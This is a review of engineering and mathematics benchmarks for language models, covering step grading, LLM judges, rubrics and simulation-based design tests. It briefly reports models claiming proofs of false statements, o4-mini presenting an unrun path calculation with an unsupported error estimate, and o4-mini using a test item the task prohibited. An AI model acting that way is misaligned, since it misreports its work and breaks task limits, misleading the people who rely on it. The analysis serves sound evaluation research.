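This scale is a reasonable answer to the argument about repairs because it scores an open repair above a silent one but below a clear rejection. Fable's reply about the gauge would probably get 2 points.

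When BrokenArXiv appeared in March 2026, models regularly claimed to have proved false statements. By August, GPT-6 Astra made no such claim in any of 168 replies. It identified the statement as false in 77 and admitted that it could not prove it in the other 91. On ArXivMath, it got 13 answers wrong and presented each one as a guess. This is a large improvement in the behaviour that critics say mathematics benchmarks neglect.

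Other models have not improved as much. The table gives the scores for October 2026 in per cent.

| Model | ArXivMath (final answers) | BrokenArXiv (false claims) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.4 | 80.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 83.0 | 39.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | 79.8 | 77.8 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 45.7 | 58.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 38.3 | 49.7 |

BrokenArXiv contains no true claims, so it cannot detect when a model wrongly rejects one, and a model that always said it could not answer would score 66.7. Gemini 4 Argon scored well below that. It was slightly ahead of Opus 5.5 on final answers but 38 points behind on false claims. Kimi K3.1 Pro got barely half as many final answers right as Gemini but did better on false claims. The two benchmarks have the same kind of source and the same subject, but Gemini's standing differs between them because one gives points for objecting to the question. An engineering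 test or any other mathematics test could do the same.

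## Step-by-step grading of worked solutions

Even when a problem is sound and the final answer is correct, the working can contain an error. An engineer who checks a calculation reads the working, partly because a colleague may reuse one of its formulas or intermediate values. Several research groups now grade language models similarly, by scoring the derivation, the chain of steps from the given data to the answer. If correct answers almost always come from sound derivations, this extra effort is unnecessary, and buyers can rely on the scores they already have.

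### Computing every intermediate value in advance

Grading a step requires knowing what it should have produced. *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2026) solves this by generating its problems with code. Experts wrote 150 Python templates covering five branches of engineering. Each template picks realistic values, writes a question, and calculates the answer along with the intermediate quantities, called milestones. Each template produced 15 problems, for a total of 2,250.

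One template asks for the viscosity of a gas. For sulfur hexafluoride at a temperature T of 430 kelvin, the question supplies the formula

μ = 2.6693 × 10⁻⁶ × √(M × T) / (σ² × Ω)

with a molar mass M of 146.06 grams per mole, a molecular diameter σ of 5.128 ångströms and a correction factor Ω of 1.1895. The milestones include

M × T = 146.06 × 430 = 62,805.8

numerator = 2.6693 × 10⁻⁶ × √62,805.8 = 6.690 × 10⁻⁴

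denominator = 5.128² × 1.1895 = 31.28

μ = 6.690 × 10⁻⁴ / 31.28 = 2.139 × 10⁻⁵ pascal-seconds

Qwen3-235B answered 6.762 × 10⁻⁵. Its numbers show that it had converted the grams to kilograms and the ångströms to metres, although the constant in the formula only works with the original units. Its last written division, 2.1155 × 10⁻⁵ divided by 3.128 × 10⁻¹⁹, comes to about 7 × 10¹³, which is absurdly large for a gas. The model instead gave a result with nearly the same digits and a plausible size. Repeating the division would have exposed the error, which a quick order-of-magnitude check would probably have missed.

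This reply got 0 for its final answer and 3 out of 7 for its milestones. A program counts a milestone as reached if the reply contains its value to within 0.5 per cent, in any of several common units. An LLM judge then looks for the milestones the program missed. The judge is given their correct values, so it doesn't have to solve the problem. Another program recalculates each line of arithmetic it can read and flags any result that doesn't follow from the numbers on that line, as it did with the division.

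Three experts approved every template, and they solved one of its problems by hand before seeing the solution. Gull and colleagues also hid 20 faulty templates among the real ones, four in each branch, and every expert rejected all four in their branch.

### Nearly equal answers, different working

Gull and colleagues tested 11 models. The table shows six of them, with all figures in per cent.

| Model | Final-answer score | Templates solved on all 15 problems | Milestones reached | Correct answers with flagged arithmetic |
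|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98.8 | 90.0 | 89.9 | 0.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.7 | 86.7 | 92.2 | 14.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 96.9 | 72.0 | 89.2 | 7.5 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 96.9 | 80.7 | 89.7 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9 | 51.3 | 89.2 | 23.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 80.8 | 31.3 | 81.2 | 14.7 |

The five best models scored between 97 and 99 per cent on final answers, and only three of the ten pairs among them differed significantly. The larger GPT-5.4 reached 99.7 per cent on a subset of the problems. Final-answer scores on this kind of exam question are therefore little help in choosing among strong models.

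Repeating a problem with new numbers separates the models better. GPT-5.4 mini and Muse Glimmer 30B had the same final-answer score, but Muse solved all 15 versions of 81 per cent of the templates, compared with 72 per cent for GPT-5.4 mini. This consistency matters to an engineer who runs the same calculation every week with different inputs. A benchmark could measure it from final answers alone, by asking each question several times with different values.

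The arithmetic flags vary even more, from 0.6 to 23.2 per cent of a model's correct answers. Most of the flags are real. Gull and colleagues had an expert check 189 of them, and the expert confirmed 171. But many of the errors are probably harmless. For example, the program flags a reply that gives 0.92979 to the power 2/3 as 0.95300 instead of 0.95263, an error too small for most engineers to reject the calculation.

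The flag rate also depends on how much arithmetic a model shows. Qwen3-235B displayed about ten calculations per reply that the program could read, and Sonnet 5 about five, but their calculations were flagged at roughly equal rates. A benchmark that ranked models by the flag rate would therefore reward them for hiding working that a reviewer wants to see. DeepSeek displayed about three calculations per reply, and its rate per calculation was still much lower than Sonnet 5's.

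### What the checks miss

To test their checks, Gull and colleagues had 15 experts grade every step in 300 replies from five other models. Together, the arithmetic program and an LLM judge that looked for wrong steps found only 36% of the steps that the experts had marked as flawed in replies with correct answers. So a solution can easily pass both checks and still contain an error.

The same study contains some of the best evidence for final-answer scoring. Of the 178 flawed steps behind correct answers, 175 were calculation slips and only three were more serious. A correct final answer also predicted almost perfectly that the experts would judge the reasoning sound, and an incorrect one that they would not. On these problems, a correct answer was a good sign that the model had understood the engineering. This may not hold for harder problems, since Gull and colleagues cite research on competition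 mathematics in which up to half of the correct answers rested on erroneous steps.

Conceptual errors behind correct answers were too rare to test the checks on, so Gull and colleagues planted 60 of them. In one, a reply about water flowing in a channel originally stated the hydraulic radius as

R = A / P = 6.48 / 7.5 = 0.864 metres

where A is the area of the flow and P is the length of channel wall in contact with the water. They changed A / P to P / A and left the numbers alone. The arithmetic is still right, and so are the milestones and the answer, so the programs flagged nothing. They missed all 60 planted errors. A colleague who copied the formula into a spreadsheet, however, would get 1.16 metres.

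Milestones can also penalize good work. One problem gives the velocity of a fluid at every point and asks for the vorticity, a measure of local rotation, at one point. The reference solution evaluates two derivatives at that point and then combines them. One model combined the derivatives before evaluating them, which gave 3x, and then substituted x = 1.3 to get the correct answer, 3.9. It reached only one of the three milestones because its method didn't need the other two.

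Wrong answers often contain a lot of correct work. The wrong answers of the four lowest-scoring models still reached 46 to 59 per cent of the milestones. Experts who read 137 wrong answers from four models attributed most of them to calculation slips, although conceptual errors were more common on harder problems. Final-answer scoring can therefore make a weak model's knowledge of engineering look worse than it is.

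Like EngiBench, EngTrace contains only problems that are meant to be sound, so it doesn't test whether a model can reject a flawed one. Its graders read only the reply, not any hidden reasoning before it, which is reasonable if the purpose is to grade a record that someone else will use.

### Eight stages and a dependency graph

A less controlled method is to have an LLM judge grade each part of a solution. *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* (Wasiq, Tawseeq and colleagues, 2026) does this with EngVQA, a set of 696 engineering problems that mostly depend on a diagram. Its grading system, EngJudge, requires a solution in eight labelled stages: characterizing the problem, stating assumptions, interpreting the diagram, selecting equations, outlining the logic, doing the algebra, interpreting the result physically and giving the final answer.

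Each stage starts with 10 points. The judge deducts 2 for a minor error, 4 for a moderate one, 7 for a major one and 10 for a critical one. Some errors also cap the stage's score. An equation whose units don't match, for instance, limits it to 2 points.

EngJudge then carries early errors forward. If Y is the score that a stage earned on its own, its adjusted score is

S = Y × (average adjusted score of the stages it depends on) / 10

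Suppose the eight stages form a simple chain, and each earns 8 points on its own. The adjusted scores are then

8, 6.4, 5.1, 4.1, 3.3, 2.6, 2.1 and 1.7

and their average is about 4.2. A solution that was 80 per cent right at every stage now looks less than half right, although the judge has found no additional errors.

The real dependency graph is less severe because it has branches. For example, the choice of equations depends on the reading of the diagram, while the algebra depends on both the equations and the logic. If the equations have an adjusted score of 6 and the logic 8, flawless algebra gets 10 × (0.6 + 0.8) / 2 = 7 points. An error in one branch therefore lowers a stage's score less when that stage also depends on another branch.

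When Gemini 3.1 Pro graded whole solutions by Gemini 2.5 Flash in a single pass, it gave them an average of 8.0 out of 10. Under EngJudge, with the same judge, the average fell to 2.9, and neither of the two models tested reached 4 in any subject. Wasiq and colleagues conclude that single-pass judges are too lenient. But their own figures allow a breakdown of the drop:

| How Gemini 2.5 Flash's solutions were scored | Average out of 10 |
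|---|---|
| One judgement of the whole solution | 8.0 |
| Eight separate judgements, simply averaged | 7.2 |
| The same, with errors carried forward through the real graph | 5.0 |
| The same, with the remaining deductions | 2.9 |

Judging the stages separately lowered the average by only 0.8 points. The other 4.3 points of the drop came from how EngJudge combines the grades and from its deductions for the solution as a whole. With a simple chain instead of the real graph, the average after carrying errors forward would have been 4.3 rather than 5.0.

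Carrying errors forward makes sense if the score is meant to show whether someone could use the solution. At the Miami bridge, the rest of the capacity calculation was useless once the designer had overstated the force that held the joint together. It makes less sense as a measure of how often a model goes wrong, because the model loses points several times for one early mistake, so a score of 2.9 doesn't mean that 71 per cent of the work was wrong.

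Some of the remaining deductions are hard to justify for engineering. EngJudge can deduct up to half of the score for wordiness, but only 10 per cent for a physically impossible result. Impossible results can also lose points within a stage, but the overall deduction still seems far too small, because an engineer would reject a whole solution that gave an efficiency above 100 per cent.

### Agreement with human graders

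Wasiq and colleagues report a correlation of 0.975 between EngJudge's scores and human scores, with an average difference of 0.67 points. This is much weaker evidence than it sounds, because they produced the human scores by adjusting EngJudge's own scores by at most 2 points. Nine students with engineering backgrounds each reviewed four problems. They first marked each step right or wrong, then saw EngJudge's score and rated it on a five-point scale from "much too low" to "much too high", which determined the adjustment.

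The two sets of scores could therefore never be far apart. If EngJudge's scores had a standard deviation of 3 points and the students had picked one of the five options at random, the correlation would still have been about

3 / √(3² + 2) = 0.90

where 2 is the variance of the random adjustments. The students chose "about right" for 49 per cent of the scores, which is more informative. To measure agreement properly, they would have had to give their own scores before they saw EngJudge's.

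The scores also depended heavily on the judge. Under EngJudge, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.9 with Qwen3-VL-32B as the judge and 2.9 with the other judge. When Qwen3-VL-32B graded in a single pass, it gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 8.9. Both judges rated Gemini 2.5 Flash above the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B, so the ranking seems more reliable than the scores. Both of these models are old or small, so their low scores are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

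The stage scores do help locate the errors. Before any errors were carried forward, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 8.1 for selecting equations but 4.3 for algebra, which agrees with EngTrace's finding that most wrong answers come from calculation slips. It also averaged 7.5 for interpreting its result physically but only 5.7 for the result itself. It had been instructed to comment on whether the magnitude was reasonable, and could apparently write a good comment even when the number was wrong.

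### A rubric with verification in it

The ERI benchmark comes closer to naming what engineers look for. Its rubric for judging replies has eight dimensions:

- accuracy
- units
- choice of method
- stated assumptions
- verification
- clarity
- realism
- traceability from the inputs to the result

Checking the result is only encouraged for basic calculations but is required for graduate and professional ones. Professional calculations must also justify their conservative choices and present the results in a form someone can act on.

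Naser and colleagues tested seven models on about a tenth of the 57,750 questions. Three LLM judges from different companies graded each reply against a reference answer, and the final score was the average of their grades. GPT-5 had the highest average, 4.48 out of 5, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 with 4.31 and DeepSeek V3.1 with 4.30. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest, 2.96.

But each judge gave only one overall score, from 1 for an incorrect or irrelevant reply to 5 for one that was accurate and well explained. Naser and colleagues report the results by field, task and difficulty, but not by dimension, so verification has no separate score. A reply that checked nothing could still get 5 if it was accurate and clear. Naser and colleagues criticize mathematics benchmarks for not scoring feasibility checks, but their own published scores have much the same gap. It would be fairly easy to close, since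 the judges could score each of the rubric's eight dimensions separately.

### How many reference answers are wrong

GPT-5 Mini wrote ERI's questions and reference answers, and no person checked all of them. Naser and colleagues argue that at most 1.7 per cent of the references contain serious hallucinated errors. They reason that if a reference is wrong, the strongest models will usually answer correctly, and the judges will mark them down for disagreeing with the reference. These models scored 3.0 or less on only 1.7 per cent of the questions.

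This works only if those models don't make the same mistake as the reference. Suppose that for a share c of the faulty references, the strong models repeat the error or the judges fail to penalize the disagreement. If all of the low-scoring questions have faulty references, the true share of faulty references is

1.7 / (1 − c) per cent

which is 1.7 per cent if c is 0, 3.4 per cent if c is 0.5, and 8.5 per cent if c is 0.8. Naser and colleagues did not measure c, so 1.7 per cent is not an upper bound.

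The value of c could be substantial because language models learn from much of the same text, including the same textbooks and popular misconceptions. OpenAI also made the model that wrote the references, as well as one of the three strongest models tested and one of the judges. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that averaging cannot remove an error that the judges share, so using more judges doesn't necessarily help.

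Naser and colleagues also argue that faulty references would affect all models equally and leave the ranking unchanged, but that isn't true if some models make the same errors as the references more often than others do. GPT-5 might gain a little from its similarity to GPT-5 Mini, for example, although this could hardly explain its 1.5-point lead over Llama 3.1 8B.

Three LLM judges from different companies screened EngTrace's 150 templates, and 147 passed after revisions. Experts then reviewed those 147 and rejected 15, about 10 per cent, by a majority of those responsible for each template. They were looking for any serious fault, including implausible scenarios, so this is only a rough comparison for ERI, not an estimate of its error rate. It does show that agreement between several models is a poor substitute for an expert who solves the problem.

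### Checks that are written and checks that catch errors

None of these benchmarks directly measures whether a model's own checks would catch an error, which is what matters to an engineer. Many models now write sentences such as "let me verify this" while they reason, and a judge with a rubric could easily give credit for them whether or not the check would catch an error.

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems and compared each possible answer a model reached with the next one. In over 90 per cent of cases, the further reasoning did not change whether the answer was recorded as right. The share of cases in which it turned a wrong answer into a right one was mostly below 2 per cent. The reasoning after the first answer made up 17 to 48 per cent of the text but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage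 points.

These figures understate the value of checking. A good check should confirm answers that are already right, so its value depends on how many wrong answers it fixes. Suppose a model's first answers are right 80 per cent of the time and further reasoning adds 2.5 percentage points. It has then fixed a net 2.5 of every 20 wrong answers, or one in eight. That is much better than 2 per cent, but a design office would not accept a checker who missed seven out of eight errors.

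Models also check their work before they reach an answer. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that 85 to 95 per cent of rechecks during mathematical reasoning confirmed the earlier result, although it relied on GPT-5 to classify the rechecks. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) reports about 19 of these local checks per solution, and finds that the corrections they produce are more likely to be right than the steps they replace. The two results are compatible. If 5 to 15 per cent of 19 checks correct something, a typical solution contains one to three useful corrections, which a comparison of only the first and last complete answers would miss.

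A model can also score higher without checking better. Kang and colleagues trained two small models on solutions with different amounts of rechecking. The models trained on the most rechecking scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the least, but 3.75 of those points came from better first answers and only 0.3 from corrections. Long and colleagues instead suppressed rechecks that seemed unnecessary, which shortened the reasoning by up to 20 per cent and left accuracy about the same. A mathematics score would hardly have reflected either change in how much the models checked.

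All of this concerns mathematics problems with complete data, and mostly small models. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) is closer to practical work. It tests ten agents on command-line tasks. The agents tried to verify 99.5 per cent of their completed solutions, so a benchmark that gave a point for attempting verification would have given almost every agent full marks. When a check reported an error, it was right in 93 per cent of cases. But many wrong solutions passed the agents' checks, and the agents repaired only about half of the errors they detected.

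Detecting an error and acting on it are separate steps here, as they were when Opus 5 accepted loads above the limit its own program had printed. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) describes a similar failure on an open-ended task. Asking models to reflect on failed attempts raised their pass rates, but 85 per cent of the new attempts repeated the original type of failure. In one case, o4-mini chose an existing test item despite mentioning in its reasoning that the task prohibited this.

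Whether checking helps also depends on the task. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) finds larger gains where solutions are easy to verify or require a lot of reasoning. An engineering calculation often has both properties, but a wrong assumption about a beam's supports produces no contradiction in the arithmetic. To catch it, a model has to question the assumption without any visible error. According to *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), such corrections make up 22 to 35 per cent of all self-corrections in reasoning models and are rare in ordinary models. Many of the doubts turn out to be unfounded, which is acceptable if the checks take little compute.

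The most direct test would be to plant an error in a model's half-finished calculation and see whether the model finds and fixes it. This would measure whether the model's checks correct errors, not just whether they appear in its written solution.

### Judges and the work they grade

An LLM judge does very well when it only has to compare an answer with a key. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a test based on Korean university entrance exams, GPT-5 checked whether each reply matched the correct answer it had been given. It agreed with a grading program on 99.3 per cent of the 70,431 replies that the program could also grade.

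Judging a solution without a reference answer is much harder. Gull and colleagues cite research finding that, without a correct reference, LLM judges agree with experts mainly on questions the judges can answer themselves. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* cites work in which judges without a reference gave too much credit to wrong answers. This is a serious limitation for engineering, where people most need a reviewer when nobody knows the answer yet.

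Giving judges a reference solution doesn't completely solve the problem. Gull and colleagues changed one digit of an intermediate value in another 60 solutions. They gave four judges these and the 60 solutions with misstated rules, such as the inverted hydraulic radius, along with the correct solution steps.

| Judge | Misstated rules caught | Changed digits caught |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 22 of 60 | 52 of 60 |
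| GPT-5 | 20 of 60 | 43 of 60 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 16 of 51 | 43 of 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 of 60 | 43 of 60 |

None of the judges flagged a correct version of the same steps. The results for misstated rules somewhat understate how many errors the judges caught, because they sometimes labeled a bad step "other" instead of a conceptual error. Counting those cases, the best judge caught 33 of 60.

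The judges probably missed these errors because the numbers were correct and they didn't check the formula closely enough, not because they couldn't solve the problems. Models of similar strength answered nearly all of EngTrace's questions correctly, and a model that can calculate the flow in a channel can surely state the formula for the hydraulic radius. Human checkers also miss errors this way, which is one reason Oak Ridge's procedure lets them do an alternate calculation. That wouldn't have caught these errors, because the numbers were right.

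Process reward models, which are trained to rate each step of a solution (usually in mathematics), did no better. Gull and colleagues tried three, and about three-quarters of the flags that the best one raised in correct answers were false. They decided to use programs wherever possible and to ask the LLM judge mainly whether a reply had reached a milestone whose value it had been given. Experts who reviewed a sample of the milestones the judge had accepted confirmed 83 of 98. The judge makes enough errors even on this narrow task that someone should check a sample of its decisions by hand.

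## Designs tested by simulation

Many different beams can carry the same load, so a benchmark that asks for a design cannot compare the reply with a single right answer. It can instead simulate how the design would behave and check the result against each requirement. The result doesn't depend on how convincing the explanation sounds, so simulation also avoids the weakness of the LLM judges that overlooked an inverted formula. Simulation is the most direct way to test whether a model's designs respect physical constraints, as long as somebody has programmed them.

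### A temperature controller in EngDesign

*Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced EngDesign, a benchmark of 101 design tasks in nine areas of engineering, including structures, control systems, robotics and analogue circuits. The model puts its design into named fields, separate from its reasoning. A script reads those fields, runs the simulation for that task, and produces a pass or fail, a score from 0 to 100 and a log. A design must meet every requirement to pass, but the task's rubric can give partial credit for meeting some of them.

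In one task, the model designs a controller that keeps a stirred tank at the right temperature by adjusting a steam valve. The task gives a measured response to a sudden change in the input. The temperature covers 28.3 per cent of its total change after 23 seconds and 63.2 per cent after 36 seconds. The model first has to describe the tank by a delay θ, during which nothing happens, and a time constant τ, which measures how slowly the temperature then responds. In a system of this kind, the two points fall at θ + τ/3 and θ + τ, so

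τ = 1.5 × (36 − 23) = 19.5 seconds

θ = 36 − 19.5 = 16.5 seconds

The controller then has to meet four requirements. Overshoot is how far the temperature goes past its target, and settling time is how long it takes to get close to the target and stay there. Gain margin is how much stronger the system's reactions could become before the temperature began to swing out of control, and phase margin is how much later they could come before the same thing happened.

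A common choice is a controller that reacts both to the current error and to the error accumulated over time:

C(s) = K × (1 + 1/(19.5s))

K sets how strongly the controller reacts, and s is the variable control engineers use in such formulas. The table compares two values of K, calculated by hand for the tank described above.

| Requirement | Limit | K = 0.5 | K = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain margin | at least 7 decibels | 11.4 | 9.1 |
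| Phase margin | at least 60 degrees | 65.8 | 58.5 |
| Overshoot | at most 10 per cent | under 1 | about 8 |
| Settling time | at most 150 seconds | about 80 | about 100 |

With K = 0.5, the model would submit 16.5 and 19.5 for the tank and the coefficients of C(s) for the controller, and would pass. With K = 0.65, the design misses one limit by 1.5 degrees and fails, but could still earn partial credit. Infinitely many other controllers would also pass without being listed in the script.

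### The 2025 results

Guo and colleagues gave 12 models or model settings three attempts at each task. OpenAI's o3 had the best pass rate, 34.4 per cent, compared with 15.7 per cent for GPT-4o. No model passed a single analogue circuit task. However, o3 averaged 49 points out of 100, so many of its failed designs met some of the requirements. It was also inconsistent, and passed all three attempts on 61 per cent of the tasks it passed at least once. Every model dates from 2025 or earlier, so these results are now out of date.

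The errors on design tasks were quite different from those on textbook problems. Guo and colleagues read the failed replies of three models and attributed 55 to 67 per cent of the errors to missing domain knowledge or violated constraints, and at most 9 per cent to calculation. On EngTrace, by contrast, most wrong answers came from calculation errors. A textbook question usually settles the method and supplies the numbers, while a designer has to choose both. The difference in errors is therefore some evidence that tests with fixed answers miss a large part of the difficulty.

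In one robotics task, o4-mini had to use a specified search algorithm to plan a path around obstacles for a vehicle with a limited turning circle. It reported the straight-line distance, 49.96 metres, without running the algorithm or accounting for the obstacles. The task also asked how far the answer might be from the correct one, and o4-mini estimated 0.05 metres with no supporting calculation.

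EngDesign cannot test whether a model would reject an impossible specification, because every task in the final set has a reference design that meets all the requirements. Contributors proposed 186 tasks, and Guo and colleagues discarded 85 for reasons that included infeasibility and unclear wording. A language model also screened the proposals for missing information, and the contributors filled the gaps it found.

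Guo and colleagues describe six failures in detail, and two of them look doubtful. In one, o4-mini had correctly derived the controller

(17.96s + 17.04) / (3.3166s)

and then divided the top and bottom by 3.3166 to get (5.414s + 5.137)/s. Guo and colleagues count this as an error that changed the controller's gain. It changed nothing, because dividing the top and bottom of a fraction by the same number leaves its value the same. A simulator would treat the two forms as identical, but a script that compared the coefficients with a reference would not.

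The other doubtful case is a 15-kilogram wheeled robot that has to climb a 10-degree slope. A hand calculation shows that the wheels need about 2.08 newton-metres of torque, and the motor supplies 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 newton-metres through the gears that o4-mini chose, but Guo and colleagues conclude that the design does not meet all the requirements. The task doesn't specify whether the motor's stated efficiency of 80 per cent reduces its torque. If it does, only 1.92 newton-metres remain and the robot cannot climb. A simulator can therefore fail a reasonable design because of an assumption that was missing from the task.

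### Improving a design that already works

Chi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier-Eng*, test a different part of the job. Engineers often have a working design and want a better one, so each of the benchmark's 47 tasks starts from a design that already satisfies the hard constraints. The model proposes a change, and the evaluator returns a score and reports whether the new design is feasible. This continues for a fixed number of rounds. The result is

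s* = the highest score of any feasible design, including the starting one

An infeasible design gets no credit however well it performs otherwise, just as an engineer would reject a design that violates a hard constraint. But an infeasible attempt uses up only one round, and the result can never be worse than the starting design.

In one Frontier-Eng experiment, gpt-oss-120b improved all 47 designs in 500 rounds, with a median of seven improvements per task. The same model solved none of Yang and Wang's 25 ordinary mechanics problems, where it had no tools. In Frontier-Eng, it could write code and see how each attempt performed. The experiment is good evidence that a fairly weak model can make useful changes when a simulator checks each one.

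It does not show that the improved designs are good, because many of the starting designs are deliberately naive. One task asks for a controller for a data centre, and its starting design postpones no computing jobs and never uses the battery. In each of four scenarios, the score is

100 × √(0.85c + 0.15w) − 5 × dropped jobs − 0.5 × overdue jobs

or zero if that is negative, where c and w are the fractions of carbon emissions and water saved. Saving just 1 per cent of each gives 100 × √0.01 = 10 points, which already counts as an improvement. Most of the gains also came early. With one search method, Claude Opus 4.6 typically made 97 per cent of its total improvement in the first quarter of the rounds.

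The same formula allows a model to trade reliability for savings. Raising savings from 10 to 20 per cent increases the score from 31.6 to 44.7, while dropping two jobs lowers it by only 10 points, so a controller that does both still scores higher. If the owner considers dropped jobs unacceptable, that controller is the wrong one to install. The scoring would have to treat designs that drop jobs as infeasible instead of only deducting points.

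Comparisons between models are also uncertain. GPT-5.4 had the best average rank of nine models, 3.54, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 at 3.63. But that was GPT-5.4's second run. Its first had an average rank of 5.68, and Chi and colleagues describe no second run for the other models. GLM-5 and gpt-oss-120b beat the starting designs most often, but neither had the best average rank, so a model that reliably improves designs may not find the best ones.

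One of the 47 tasks combines seven problems from EngDesign. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Seed 2.0 Pro tied for first on it, while GPT-5.4 came eighth and Claude Opus 4.6 last. These are ranks after 100 rounds of search, so they don't show how far pass rates have risen since 2025.

### Bridges that obey the rules and collapse

A design can satisfy every written rule and still not work. *PolyBridgeBench* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests separately whether a bridge design follows the rules and whether it works. The model gets a picture of the gap to bridge, the loads, and the available materials and their costs, and has to specify every joint and member. A program first checks the design against the rules, such as the maximum member length, the connections and the budget. Only designs that pass go into the physics engine of Poly Bridge, a bridge-building video game, where every vehicle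 has to get across within 12 seconds.

A model gets three attempts at each of 189 levels. It receives an error message after an illegal design and four images of the failed run after a collapse. In the strict version, the budget for each level comes from a bridge that a person built. The loose version relaxes the cost limit. The table shows the percentage of levels on which each model produced at least one legal or working bridge.

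| Model | Legal, loose budget | Working, loose budget | Legal, strict budget | Working, strict budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97.9 | 81.5 | 88.4 | 50.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.3 | 84.7 | 37.0 | 24.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 79.9 | 46.0 | 49.7 | 14.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.1 | 33.9 | 40.7 | 7.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 41.8 | 18.5 | 29.1 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 92.1 | 12.2 | 61.4 | 1.6 |

A benchmark that checked only the rules would have rated Qwen3-VL-Plus almost as highly as Claude Sonnet 5 on the loose budget, but Qwen3-VL-Plus built a working bridge on only 12 per cent of the levels. This is probably the clearest evidence that checking a design against written rules, though relatively easy, cannot replace simulating it.

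The strict budget reversed the order of the two best models, and the measurements help explain why. Gemini 3 Flash produced a legal bridge on only 37.0 per cent of the strict levels and a working one on 24.9 per cent, so it succeeded on 67 per cent of the levels where its bridge was legal. The share for Claude Sonnet 5 was 57 per cent. Gemini's main difficulty was staying within the rules, especially the budget, while Claude Sonnet 5's legal bridges failed under load more often.

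All the models were poor at repairing a bridge after a collapse. On the strict budget, Claude Sonnet 5 recovered on 22 per cent of the levels where it had the chance, and GPT-5.2 never did. Most of the improvement over three attempts must therefore have come from other changes, such as correcting rule violations after an error message. However, this is a harsh test of diagnosis, because the images show the bridge falling but not the force in each member, which an engineer would look at first.

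Forty of the levels combine several difficulties, such as heavy loads, restricted materials and a clearance zone. With the strict budget, Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded on 15 per cent of these levels and Gemini 3 Flash on 5 per cent. The other four models failed every time.

GPT-5.2's results are also weak evidence against choosing a model by its mathematics scores. Its Pro version set the FrontierMath record early in 2026, but GPT-5.2 built fewer working bridges than Gemma 4, an open-weight model with 31 billion parameters, on both budgets. Its first attempts were nearly always illegal, so it may have done worse because of the output format or the amount of reasoning it was allowed, rather than a poor understanding of structures.

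### Three levels of feasibility

A simulator needs the complete design, but people often submit only the results of their calculations. *Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines how much a program can check from those results alone. It uses 18 problems from Chinese and international modelling competitions. The model works with files and code for up to four hours and submits one file of numbers.

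Wu and colleagues distinguish three levels of feasibility. One of the problems, designing a solar power plant with a field of mirrors, has examples of all three.

| Level | Example | Can a program settle it from the submitted file? |
|---|---|---|
| Value ranges | The mirrors stand 2 to 6 metres high, and the reported power is at least 60 megawatts | Yes |
| Internal consistency | The total mirror area equals the number of mirrors times the width and height of each | Yes, if the file contains all these quantities |
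| Physical truth | The mirrors would really produce 60 megawatts | No, unless the file also describes the full layout and a separate program simulates it |

An answer that fails a mandatory check gets zero for the whole problem. Wu and colleagues report seven such penalties. Four were for solar plants with too little power or a mirror below the minimum height, and one was for a smoke-screen plan that failed when a separate program replayed it. They also restated many of the range and consistency checks as 624 small theorems in the proof language Lean. This protects against mistakes in the checking program, but the proofs use only the information in the submitted file, so they cannot establish that it is physically true either.

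Another problem shows how an answer can pass at the first two levels and still be wrong. A long chain of benches, carried like a festival dragon, follows a curved path, and no handle on it may move faster than 2 metres per second. How fast can the head go? If the fastest handle moves r times as fast as the head, the limit is 2/r. A prize-winning human team calculated r once per second, found a maximum of 1.422, and answered

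2 / 1.422 = 1.406 metres per second

The real maximum, 1.605, came 14.48 seconds into the movement, between two of the times the team had checked. At the team's speed, a handle would have reached 1.406 × 1.605 = 2.257 metres per second. The correct answer is 2 / 1.605 = 1.246.

The team's speed is plausible, and their two numbers multiply to 2, as they should. A program that checked only the ranges and this equation would have accepted the answer. Somebody had to repeat the simulation with smaller time steps to find the mistake.

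Wu and colleagues first used the team's incorrect answer as the reference. Twelve models gave the correct speed and scored about 50 per cent, while two repeated the team's mistake and scored 100 per cent. Wu and colleagues corrected the reference and later began comparing each reply with several prize-winning papers. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash both gave the correct speed but scored 83.4 per cent under the new method, presumably because some of the papers gave other values.

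The overall scores therefore measure closeness to good human answers more than correctness. GPT-6 Astra averaged 64.6 per cent, Claude Fable 5.1 63.1 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 59.8. Wu and colleagues attribute many low scores to differences in scale or scope, such as a model reporting an index from 0 to 1 when the reference used a raw value near 1,080. GPT-6 Astra's average therefore does not mean that it got a third of the problems wrong.

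### What a passing simulation certifies

A pass means that the design met the programmed limits in the simulated conditions. Its value depends partly on the simulator's fidelity, or how closely it reproduces the real system. If the tank's real delay were 25 seconds but the simulation used 16.5, the controller with K = 0.5 would pass in simulation but break three of the four requirements on the real tank. Its phase margin would be only 53 degrees, it would overshoot by about 15 per cent, and it would take about 180 seconds to settle within 2 per cent of the target.

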